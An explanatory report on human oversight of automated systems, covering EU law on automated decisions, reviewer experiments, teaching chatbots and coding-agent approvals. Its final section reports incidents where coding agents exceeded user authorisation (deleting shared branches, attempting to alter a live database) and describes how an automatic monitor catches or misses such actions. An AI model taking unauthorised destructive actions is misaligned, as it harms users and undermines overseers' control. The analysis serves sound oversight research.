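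The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

So a bank employee who formally signs the refusal does not take the score outside Article 22. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. This is awkward for a scoring company, because its legal duties depend on how its customers use the score, and the same score could count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another.

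### One loan, decided in two ways

Suppose Anna applies for a car loan that would cost her €350 a month. A credit agency gives her a score of 62, and the bank's cut-off is 70.

At one bank, a loan officer sees the applicant's score and a recommendation to refuse the loan. She has no payslips or bank statements, and she would need written permission from the regional office to approve it. She confirms the refusal. Last year the bank's officers approved four of the 1,000 applicants who scored below the cut-off.

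At another bank, the officer has Anna's payslips and statements and can see that an unpaid phone bill lowered her score. Anna shows him that she had disputed the bill and has since paid it. She has €700 left each month after her usual expenses, so he concludes that she can afford the loan and approves it on his own authority. If she had only €200 left, he would refuse, and that would also be a real decision even though it agreed with the score.

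The first bank's case closely resembles SCHUFA. The bank refuses 99.6% of applicants with low scores, so the agency's score would probably count as an automated decision. The agency would then need one of the three exceptions, and Anna could ask it how it arrived at 62. At the second bank, the score would probably not be decisive if officers regularly approved people who scored below the cut-off.

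The CJEU did not set a percentage of cases in which officers must follow a score for it to count as decisive. That percentage alone would be a poor test, since careful officers may agree with an accurate score almost every time. A court would learn more by asking what information the officers had and whether they could approve a loan without consulting anyone. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. Anna's case is ambiguous because the officer has to decide whether a disputed phone bill is evidence of how she repays loans.

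### Article 14: what a reviewer must be able to do

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions no longer applies once a person genuinely makes the decision, but the AI Act's oversight rules still apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In Anna's case, the credit agency would be the provider and the bank the deployer. A bank that built its own scoring system would be both.

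Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of July 2026) mainly sets duties for the provider. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, from foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. For example, a credit agency that knows banks treat its score as final can't assume that they will read it alongside other evidence.

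Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. For example, the agency could make the software show which facts lowered a score, and could tell the bank to check a sample of refusals.

Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

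- **Understand and monitor.** They must understand the system's relevant abilities and limits and be able to notice when it malfunctions. A loan officer might need to know that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** They must remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much.
- **Interpret.** They must be able to interpret the output correctly. An officer who sees a 62 should know how often applicants with that score fail to repay.
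- **Disregard.** They must be able to decide in any situation not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output.
- **Stop.** They must be able to intervene or bring the system safely to a halt. With a credit score, this could mean suspending automatic refusals after a database fault like the one in Allegheny County.

The duty about automation bias is the weakest of these, because being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. A provider could put a warning on every screen, and officers could still approve whatever the software recommended. The duties to make the output interpretable and reversible are more useful, since they can help an officer understand the output and reverse it.

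None of these four paragraphs requires a human in the loop in the strict sense. A system that acts on its own can comply if people can watch it and intervene effectively. Only paragraph 5 requires human approval before anyone acts, and it covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

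Two reviewers catch more false matches when they verify separately. Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about four false matches get past both. If the second reviewer follows the first, 20 get past. But two separate reviewers also reject more correct matches than one would. If each wrongly rejects 5%, together they reject almost 10%.

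The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match could lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's guide for businesses, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. The text of the article also requires the deployer to give them the necessary support.

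This division makes sense because the agency and the bank control different things. The agency can build an override button, but only the bank can stop managers from penalising officers who use it. The bank can train its officers to read a score, but it can't show them the reasons for the score if the agency's software hides those reasons.

An officer also needs time to look at each case. Neither article sets a minimum, though "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time. A bank that gave its officers ten seconds per application would struggle to argue that it had supported their oversight. It is not yet clear how strictly regulators will interpret the phrase.

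### High-risk duties from December 2027

Companies have more time to comply with the AI Act than the EU originally planned. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it with effect from 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Article 22 of the GDPR is already in force.

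The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, when the technical standards for high-risk systems were running late. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Without standards, a company has little guidance on how much training is enough or how to judge an interface. McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you*, a column for The Next Web, that nobody has explained exactly how companies should provide a competent, trained and authorised human, or how regulators will enforce the rule.

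### Recruiters and bankers who mostly ignored the AI

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, had already tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

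In February 2023 the researchers recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, a task that stood for performance at work. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and they could then repay as much as they liked.

The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used the applicants' gender and nationality along with their age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" AI did not use gender or nationality.

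That summer, each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave some professionals the generic AI's recommendations, some the fair AI's and some none. They told those who got recommendations which kind of AI they had and whether relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if they chose better applicants.

They made little use of the advice. Even when an AI's recommendation strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored the recommendation. They followed the fair AI no more than the generic one.

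| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: average repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| If they had always followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters: average sums solved by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If they had always followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals without AI did no better than chance, and having AI did not help. But the table probably exaggerates how good the AI was, because the researchers trained the models on the applicants the professionals were choosing from and had no separate group to test them on.

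Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the German professionals' preference for Germans. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and made the professionals less likely to choose Italians.

In both publications, the generic AI shifted choices toward men, but they differ on how far. According to the conference paper, a bias against men turned into a bias against women. In the detailed results of the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by the same researchers, the generic AI reduced the overall bias against men, and a bias against women appeared among male professionals.

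### Did the human overseers reduce discrimination?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. This is right if the comparison is with the professionals' decisions without AI, since they were more biased against Italians when they used the generic AI.

An employer that already uses a discriminatory AI and is deciding whether to add a reviewer needs instead to compare the reviewer's decisions with those the AI would make alone. Suppose the AI always recommended the man when choosing between a man and a woman, and reviewers followed it 55% of the time. They would choose the woman in 45% of cases, whereas the AI alone would never choose her. The reviewers would have removed most of the discrimination, but only because they mostly ignored the AI, and tossing a coin would have removed all of it.

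Because of the same habit, German professionals continued to favour Germans even when advised by the fair AI, which treated nationality as irrelevant. Staff in Allegheny County, whose decisions also showed a smaller racial gap than their tool's, had information that the tool lacked, whereas the professionals in the experiment had no more information about the applicants than the generic AI did.

The recruiters and bankers in the experiment also couldn't use much of their expertise. Recruiters aren't trained to predict who can add quickly, and bankers normally know more than six facts about a borrower. People might also take more care over a real job or mortgage. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to an unfamiliar AI than of how much discrimination occurs in European banks.

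This experiment does show a problem with Article 14's emphasis on automation bias. The reviewers relied on the AI too little, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. A warning against relying on it too much could have made them ignore even more good advice. The doctors who classified heart sounds in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment also overrode too many correct answers while their AI was working well.

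The professionals' descriptions of their own behaviour were unreliable. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to follow its recommendations. People who used the generic AI and people who used the fair AI also rated their systems equally fair. A company will therefore learn little about whether its reviewers use AI critically by asking them.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest another obstacle. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Giving such a person authority to override the AI will not reduce discrimination if the employer's preferences are discriminatory. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

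### Green's objection and the replies

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued that rules requiring human oversight wrongly assume that officials can tell good algorithmic advice from bad and correct the bad. He reviewed the research and found that people generally can't do this reliably. He concluded that the rules fail to protect people and also do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to use. When such a system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to oversee it.

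Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal. Under such a rule, the Dutch police would have had to test whether intelligence officers could recognise bad burglary predictions before relying on the officers to do so.

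People can sometimes do what Green doubts they can. Staff in Allegheny County investigated many children whose scores were wrongly low, but they had independent evidence and experience of deciding without a score. Their success is good reason to reject the claim that oversight always fails, but it also supports Green's demand for testing, because an agency can't assume that its own staff will have the same advantages.

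Another reply is that human review serves purposes besides catching errors. Anna may want someone to hear her explanation of the phone bill and give reasons for refusing her. Abolishing the right to human intervention because reviewers miss many errors would deny her that. But Green's proposal doesn't require abolishing that right. A bank could offer a hearing with a person without claiming that its loan officers make a poor scoring system safe.

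Johann Laux, who also co-wrote the paper comparing reviewers to gates and switches, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes designing institutions that don't depend on trusting them. He borrows six principles from democratic government, where constitutions limit officials' power because officials are fallible. The principles include requiring overseers to justify what they do, limiting how long they hold the role, and having several people decide together.

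A bank could apply these ideas by making officers give brief reasons for accepting a score as well as for overriding it, which would remove the incentive to agree with the score just to avoid paperwork. It could also move officers to other work after a fixed period. A second team could decide a sample of applications again without seeing the first decisions.

Laux's approach addresses laziness and pressure better than biases that reviewers share. If most German loan officers prefer German applicants, a panel of three will often share that preference, and someone would have to compare approval rates across many files to find it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends this kind of continuous monitoring, guidelines on when to override the AI, and data for reviewers on their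 own performance and possible biases.

Green's and Laux's proposals are largely compatible. Laux offers ways to make oversight more reliable, and Green's test would show whether they had worked.

### Does the law require evidence?

Article 14 mostly requires that oversight be possible. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable those people to understand, interpret and override it. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong outputs reviewers correct, or how many correct outputs they replace with wrong ones.

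The word "effectively" in Article 14 could be read more strictly. Article 9 requires providers to test that their high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 14. A regulator could argue that a provider can't know whether people can oversee its system effectively without having some people try. But the Act doesn't specify such a trial or set a pass mark.

"Effective" could also mean different things. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and using it so well that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. A loan officer could meet the first standard by processing applications by hand when the software crashes, and still miss most of its wrong scores.

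Regulators can check some duties directly, by pressing the stop button or confirming that an officer can reverse a refusal, but checking whether an officer remains aware of automation bias is much harder. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with such requirements. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific rules on human involvement, so the difficulty isn't limited to Europe.

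Before the deadline, a bank could test whether its officers catch wrong scores by planting some in past applications whose outcomes it knows and having the officers decide them again. The test would be incomplete, because the bank knows the outcomes only of loans it granted, but it would reveal far more about the officers' oversight than a certificate that they had attended a training course.

The Act allows reviewers' observations to reach developers through the reviewers' employer. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform the provider. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use, including data from deployers. If Anna's loan officer notices that disputed phone bills keep lowering scores unfairly, she can tell the bank, and the bank can tell the agency.

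These articles don't give the officer a right to contact the agency herself or to receive an answer. The Dutch intelligence officers could write directly to their developers, but they achieved nothing when they reported that the system was probably misreading burglary times. Gaudeul and colleagues want AI systems to include a way for overseers to help improve them. A provider that took this seriously would record each suspected error pattern, check it against the data, and tell the reviewer what it had changed or why it had changed nothing.

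## Teaching chatbots: educators who help build and review them

Under the AI Act, a reviewer's observations may reach the developers only through her employer. In the summer of 2025, the developers of a teaching chatbot at a private US university could directly consult the experts whose advice they wanted it to imitate. The chatbot ran on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words, which can reply to almost anything a person types. Its replies read fluently whether or not they are true, and the same question can produce different replies, so nobody can check them all in advance.

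*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of the team building InstructAI, a chatbot that advises lecturers on their teaching. The team's three developers worked with the university's teaching centre, whose consultants already gave such advice in person. Szymanski joined the team and observed it for 70.8 hours, but left the decisions to the developers.

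### A shortage of conversations

The developers wanted to train the model on real consultations and compare its replies with them. But recording consultations would have required consent and might have stopped lecturers from speaking openly, so the developers staged some instead. They could recruit only four participants, and the transcripts were full of fillers that took a long time to remove.

As their next workaround, they reversed the roles by building a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem. 18 experts typed the advice they would give, producing more than 130 dialogues. The experts could work whenever they liked for hourly pay, but the problems soon became repetitive. One expert managed only two or three at a time and looked for unusual ones to stay interested. Short typed answers also left out much of the reasoning behind the advice.

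The dialogues were useful for evaluation, but there were too few to train the model. The developers therefore generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues that resembled the real ones, a technique called augmentation. They were short of time and checked only the replies of the model trained on these dialogues, not the dialogues themselves. An expert could have checked a random sample of 149 in about 12 hours, at five minutes each, and would very probably have found bad advice if 2% of the dialogues contained it.

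### From an expert's judgement to a written rule

Experts couldn't read every reply the chatbot produced, so the developers used a second language model to score replies against written criteria. They drafted the criteria from online guides to good practice but found the results too generic. The project manager estimated that the developers' own criteria would get them to six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine.

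The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft criteria, compared the judge's scores with their own opinions of the same replies, and then tried the chatbot. They made the criteria more descriptive and clarified the scales. But they couldn't see how a new wording would change the scores, so they made only minor edits. Some also found the task confusing because they were evaluating the criteria that the judge used to evaluate the chatbot.

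In an invented example, a lecturer tells a consultant that her students never speak in seminars. Before recommending anything, he asks how many students she has and what happens when she asks them a question, because silence in a group of eight often has different causes from silence in a group of 80. He has done this for years without thinking of it as a rule.

The developers' draft covers only whether a reply is "relevant and helpful". In the workshop, the consultant turns his habit of asking about the class before recommending a method into a criterion. A reply scores 1 if it recommends something at once, 3 if it contains a general question, and 5 if it contains a question whose answer would change the advice.

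The judge can now apply part of the consultant's expertise to thousands of replies. A developer who has never taught can see why a reply scored badly, and another consultant can object to the rule, which they couldn't do when it was only a habit.

The consultant's sense of when to break the rule gets lost. A lecturer whose seminar starts in ten minutes needs one good idea, but a reply that offers an idea gets a score of 1. The experts can add an exception for cases like hers, but only if they think of it. If the developers use the scores to adjust the chatbot, as the InstructAI team did, it may end up asking everyone questions.

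Automated marking has a similar gap. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) describes a marking system that mainly encodes official standards, such as descriptions of each performance band. It only partly covers what markers learn from experience, such as how much evidence is enough. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) notes that instructors often add private criteria for a particular assignment because the public ones are too general. The instructor in its test had a private rubric, so some of what public criteria leave out isn't hard to put into words, and developers may only need to ask for it.

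### When a model replaces the expert's assessment

The InstructAI team first asked experts to rate the chatbot's replies. This soon proved too tedious, because the experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied and justify every rating. The developers took over the rating because they believed the workshops had taught them how experts would judge. They also adjusted the automated judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the experts' and their own. Even then, its scores could change when the technical lead added to the instructions.

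The developers probably learned something from the experts, as in the mutual learning that van den Broek and colleagues describe, but the developers' confidence is weak evidence of how much they learned. Agreement between the judge and the people is also less impressive if the team adjusted the judge until it agreed with them. A better test would compare the judge's ratings with experts' ratings on new replies that were not used in the adjustments.

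Replacing experts with a model can still improve oversight, because the model can check far more replies. If 5% of 10,000 replies are bad, a model that checks them all and catches half of the bad ones finds 250. An expert who catches 80% but has time to read only 100 replies finds about four.

The judge may miss many bad replies for the same reason. If no criterion covers confidentiality, for example, it may pass every reply that encourages a lecturer to tell the class about a student's illness, even though an expert might object to the first one she saw. Experts should therefore keep reading a random sample of the replies the judge has passed, and add a criterion when they find a problem that the existing ones don't cover.

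When choosing criteria, the developers took perfect scores on most replies as a sign that a criterion might be unimportant, and tried another. That makes sense for comparing two models, but a criterion that every reply meets today may reveal a fault after the next update.

### Why the experts took part, and what worried them

The experts took part out of curiosity, for the pay, and because they trusted the university. One, a self-described AI sceptic, thought the project needed people with different opinions. The experts said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

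After meeting the tool's designers, one expert looked forward to recommending it to lecturers and wasn't worried about an organisation with thoughtful leaders. The same expert said of the simulated lecturer, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks", and described the project as trying to take the expert's job. Most of the experts doubted that a chatbot could replace them, because lecturers need someone discreet to talk to about problems that could damage their careers. But the allocators at Weave had also thought they were indispensable, and the company cut their number by about half.

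After the developers used the experts' dialogues to generate synthetic ones, it was also hard to trace whose advice the chatbot was giving. An expert who changed her mind could ask for her dialogues back, but could hardly remove their influence from the other 1,000. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their contributions will be used for training, evaluation or deployment. They also suggest agreements that restrict the material's use, for example to one organisation. Such a restriction would have suited these experts, because their trust depended on who was running the project, which can change.

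### Eight tutors without a common standard

In the study by Faas and colleagues, tutors reviewed a chatbot that students were already using. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the chatbot should have behaved. Students had 2,493 interactions with the chatbot during the course. If each was a separate conversation and no two tutors reviewed the same one, tutors doing the minimum for 12 weeks would have read about a fifth of them.

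The tutors had a new interface from week nine. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' feedback, mainly so that it would keep its explanations of context short and give away less in its hints.

| Change | What the tutors thought of it |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Made the work more stimulating, though still repetitive |
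| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Inbox with comments on their feedback | Useful, but they wanted comments more often |
| Button for saving a conversation for later | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Allowed direct corrections, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised instructions for the assistant | Made the purpose of reviewing clearer, but they wanted continuous changes |

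After the changes, seven of the eight tutors gave higher ratings for mastery, which covered clear goals and feedback on their performance. All but one rated contact with other people the same or lower, even though they praised the sharing page. They had used the new interface for only about three weeks, at a busy time of term, so these ratings are weak evidence of its lasting effect. The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered.

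Some of that feedback was contradictory. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation and the opposite problem in another. For example, an assistant may give one student the solution too early and leave another stuck for too long. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the course must decide what the assistant should do. Workshops like InstructAI's could have helped the tutors agree on criteria before they began.

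Tutors used the popular filter to find stimulating conversations, so nobody will read the dull ones, even if those contain the errors. The course could assign two of each tutor's five conversations at random and let the tutor choose the other three.

### Oversight as a job

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had already studied what makes such work unpleasant. They asked 12 computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began re-marking every answer, then realised they couldn't finish. Some felt useless, others bored or frustrated. One participant had a better experience by looking for students the AI might have failed unfairly.

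The participants then designed their own interfaces. Two of the four groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark and kept only a button for finishing the whole task. Participants had found that controls for individual marks led them to start grading again.

The researchers interpreted these experiences with SMART, a model from work psychology. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. The statistics tutors had plenty of autonomy and a manageable workload, but their task had little variety, and they rarely saw their work affect the assistant or the students. One complained that the task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons".

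This matters for safety because two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, self-control and the intention to reduce risk, are hard to maintain when the work seems pointless. A tutor who believes that nobody uses her corrections has little reason to keep reading conversations carefully.

Neither study measured how many errors the reviewers caught, though. The two studies also share three authors and the same model of good work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Making the job more enjoyable could even make review worse. For instance, a reviewer who looks only for unfair failures will miss students who passed by mistake. An employer could test this by planting errors before and after redesigning the job and comparing the share that reviewers catch.

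### When the student has already read the answer

Suppose the statistics assistant tells a student that a *p*-value of 0.03 means there is a 3% chance that a drug has no effect. This is a common mistake. The *p*-value is the chance of getting results at least this extreme if the drug has no effect. A tutor who must approve each reply can correct the mistake before the student sees it. If the tutor only reads the conversation on Friday, the student may have already repeated the mistake in Thursday's homework, but the tutor can still write to her before the exam.

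Reviewing conversations afterward is better at finding recurring errors than at protecting a particular student. If tutors read a random fifth of the conversations, a mistake that occurs in only one has an 80% chance of going unread. If it occurs in 20, they have about a 99% chance of reading at least one of them. Developers can then correct the assistant for later students and search the logs for other conversations with the same error, so that tutors can message everyone who got the wrong answer.

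*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. In their maths lessons, some pupils received pre-written hints and others chatted with a tutor. In some of these chats, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted the messages, and one of 17 experienced tutors had to approve, edit or replace each one before the pupil saw it.

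The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. When they edited a draft, it was most often to change the pace (44.3% of edits). The model's instructions were to guide pupils by asking questions, and its drafts sometimes included more questions after a pupil had found the answer or was losing patience. The instructions had no exceptions for these cases, so the tutors made them by editing the drafts. Someone reading the chats a week later could have noticed the pattern, but too late to keep that pupil from giving up.

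Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had also learned from the model, for example to ask pupils how they had reached an answer. That makes reviewing more rewarding, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn their standards from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

The trial reports only five factual errors and no harmful content. However, the tutors looked for these among the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count may leave out errors in the drafts they approved. We therefore can't use it to work out what share of errors the tutors caught unless someone else checks a sample of the approved drafts.

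Pupils did at least as well with the supervised AI as with a tutor alone. They answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after working with the supervised AI and 60.7% after working with a tutor alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Google and Eedi, the company whose platform the schools used, ran the trial themselves. No pupils used the AI unsupervised, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' approval contributed.

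Approval also requires a tutor to be on duty whenever a student writes. That is feasible in a scheduled maths lesson but expensive for an assistant that students use at midnight. One tutor can supervise several chats at once, and 82.4% of the tutors in the trial considered this the AI's most useful feature. Each additional chat, though, leaves less time to read the drafts. For most homework questions, later review is probably good enough if someone contacts the students who got a wrong answer. But a student who asks whether a missed deadline means she has failed the course might drop out before anyone reads the log, so the assistant should pass that question to a person.

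## AI coding agents: approving actions and reviewing code

Unlike a chatbot, a coding agent can do harm without anyone following its advice. It is a program that uses a large language model to read a project's files, edit code and run commands on a computer. If a programmer asks it to repair a shop's payment page, it might open a dozen files, change three of them, run the tests and try again if they fail.

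People can check this work at two points. Before a risky action, the agent can show a permission prompt and wait for the user's approval. This can stop a command that would delete the shop's orders, which a reviewer reading the code the next day would be too late to prevent. Once the code is ready, the agent or its user submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that another developer can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the shared code. Code review can catch a page that charges customers twice, a mistake that no single command would reveal.

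### What permission prompts catch

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The company's incident log includes one case in which an agent deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and another in which an agent tried to alter a live database. By August 2026, the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

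A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are probably harmless. Similarly, a low override rate alone wouldn't have been enough to fault Cigna's doctors. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting a task, so they were clearly reading at least some of them. Plans are easier to judge than commands because they describe the whole task in ordinary language, although a user may reject a plan because she wants something different.

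Anthropic got better evidence by planting dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

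| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automatic check alone, so the testers added almost nothing.

The testers had nothing to lose, so developers might check a command more carefully when it could wreck their own company's database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that don't stop for approval can work for longer. The company advertises that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. An independent team should repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects.

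A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with permission checks switched off, and almost half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt.

### Replacing the user with an automatic check

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the proposed command, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the second model blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval.

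Auto mode did somewhat worse on real mistakes than on the planted commands. Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a pull request doesn't necessarily authorise it to overwrite the history of the shared code.

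The check also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous. At these rates, the check would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions. A wrong block usually just makes the agent retry once, while a missed command could destroy a database. The check is worthwhile as long as a missed dangerous action does more than about five times as much harm as a retry.

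Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

The experiment shows that auto mode beats a typical person clicking through prompts, but not whether it beats an engineer who reads every command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

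### Watching instead of approving

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the rate of user interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%.

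Experienced users may have tired of the prompts and stopped checking, or they may have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* favours the second explanation and reports that these users interrupt more often during complex tasks. The study itself, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that people may simply be changing a default setting they never liked.

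The rise in interruptions may not mean that users are watching more closely. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once she turns off the approval prompts, she can only interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise even if she were no more vigilant than before. She may also interrupt to add a request or correct a misunderstanding, without preventing any harm. Anthropic could test how vigilant users are by planting dangerous-looking actions in sessions without approval prompts and counting how many users interrupt.

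Watching also works only for mistakes that unfold slowly. A user who sees the agent building the wrong kind of payment page can stop it and lose a few minutes' work, but the agent may delete the orders in less than a second. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier, and few people will watch a screen closely for that long. A person or a program still needs to check actions that can't be undone before the agent takes them.

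### Reviewing three times as many changes

Code review brings in a second person, who may not have time to read everything the agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged into the shared code per engineer.

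The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then AI had written about 90% of them. He et al.'s main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's own output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase came from company-wide changes that they couldn't confidently attribute to AI.

Across the company, pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The table converts these shares into approximate numbers of pull requests, assuming 100 before the mandate.

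| What reviewers did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that got no human review rose about ninefold. Automated reviewers partly made up for this, checking 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%.

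The company's usual quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

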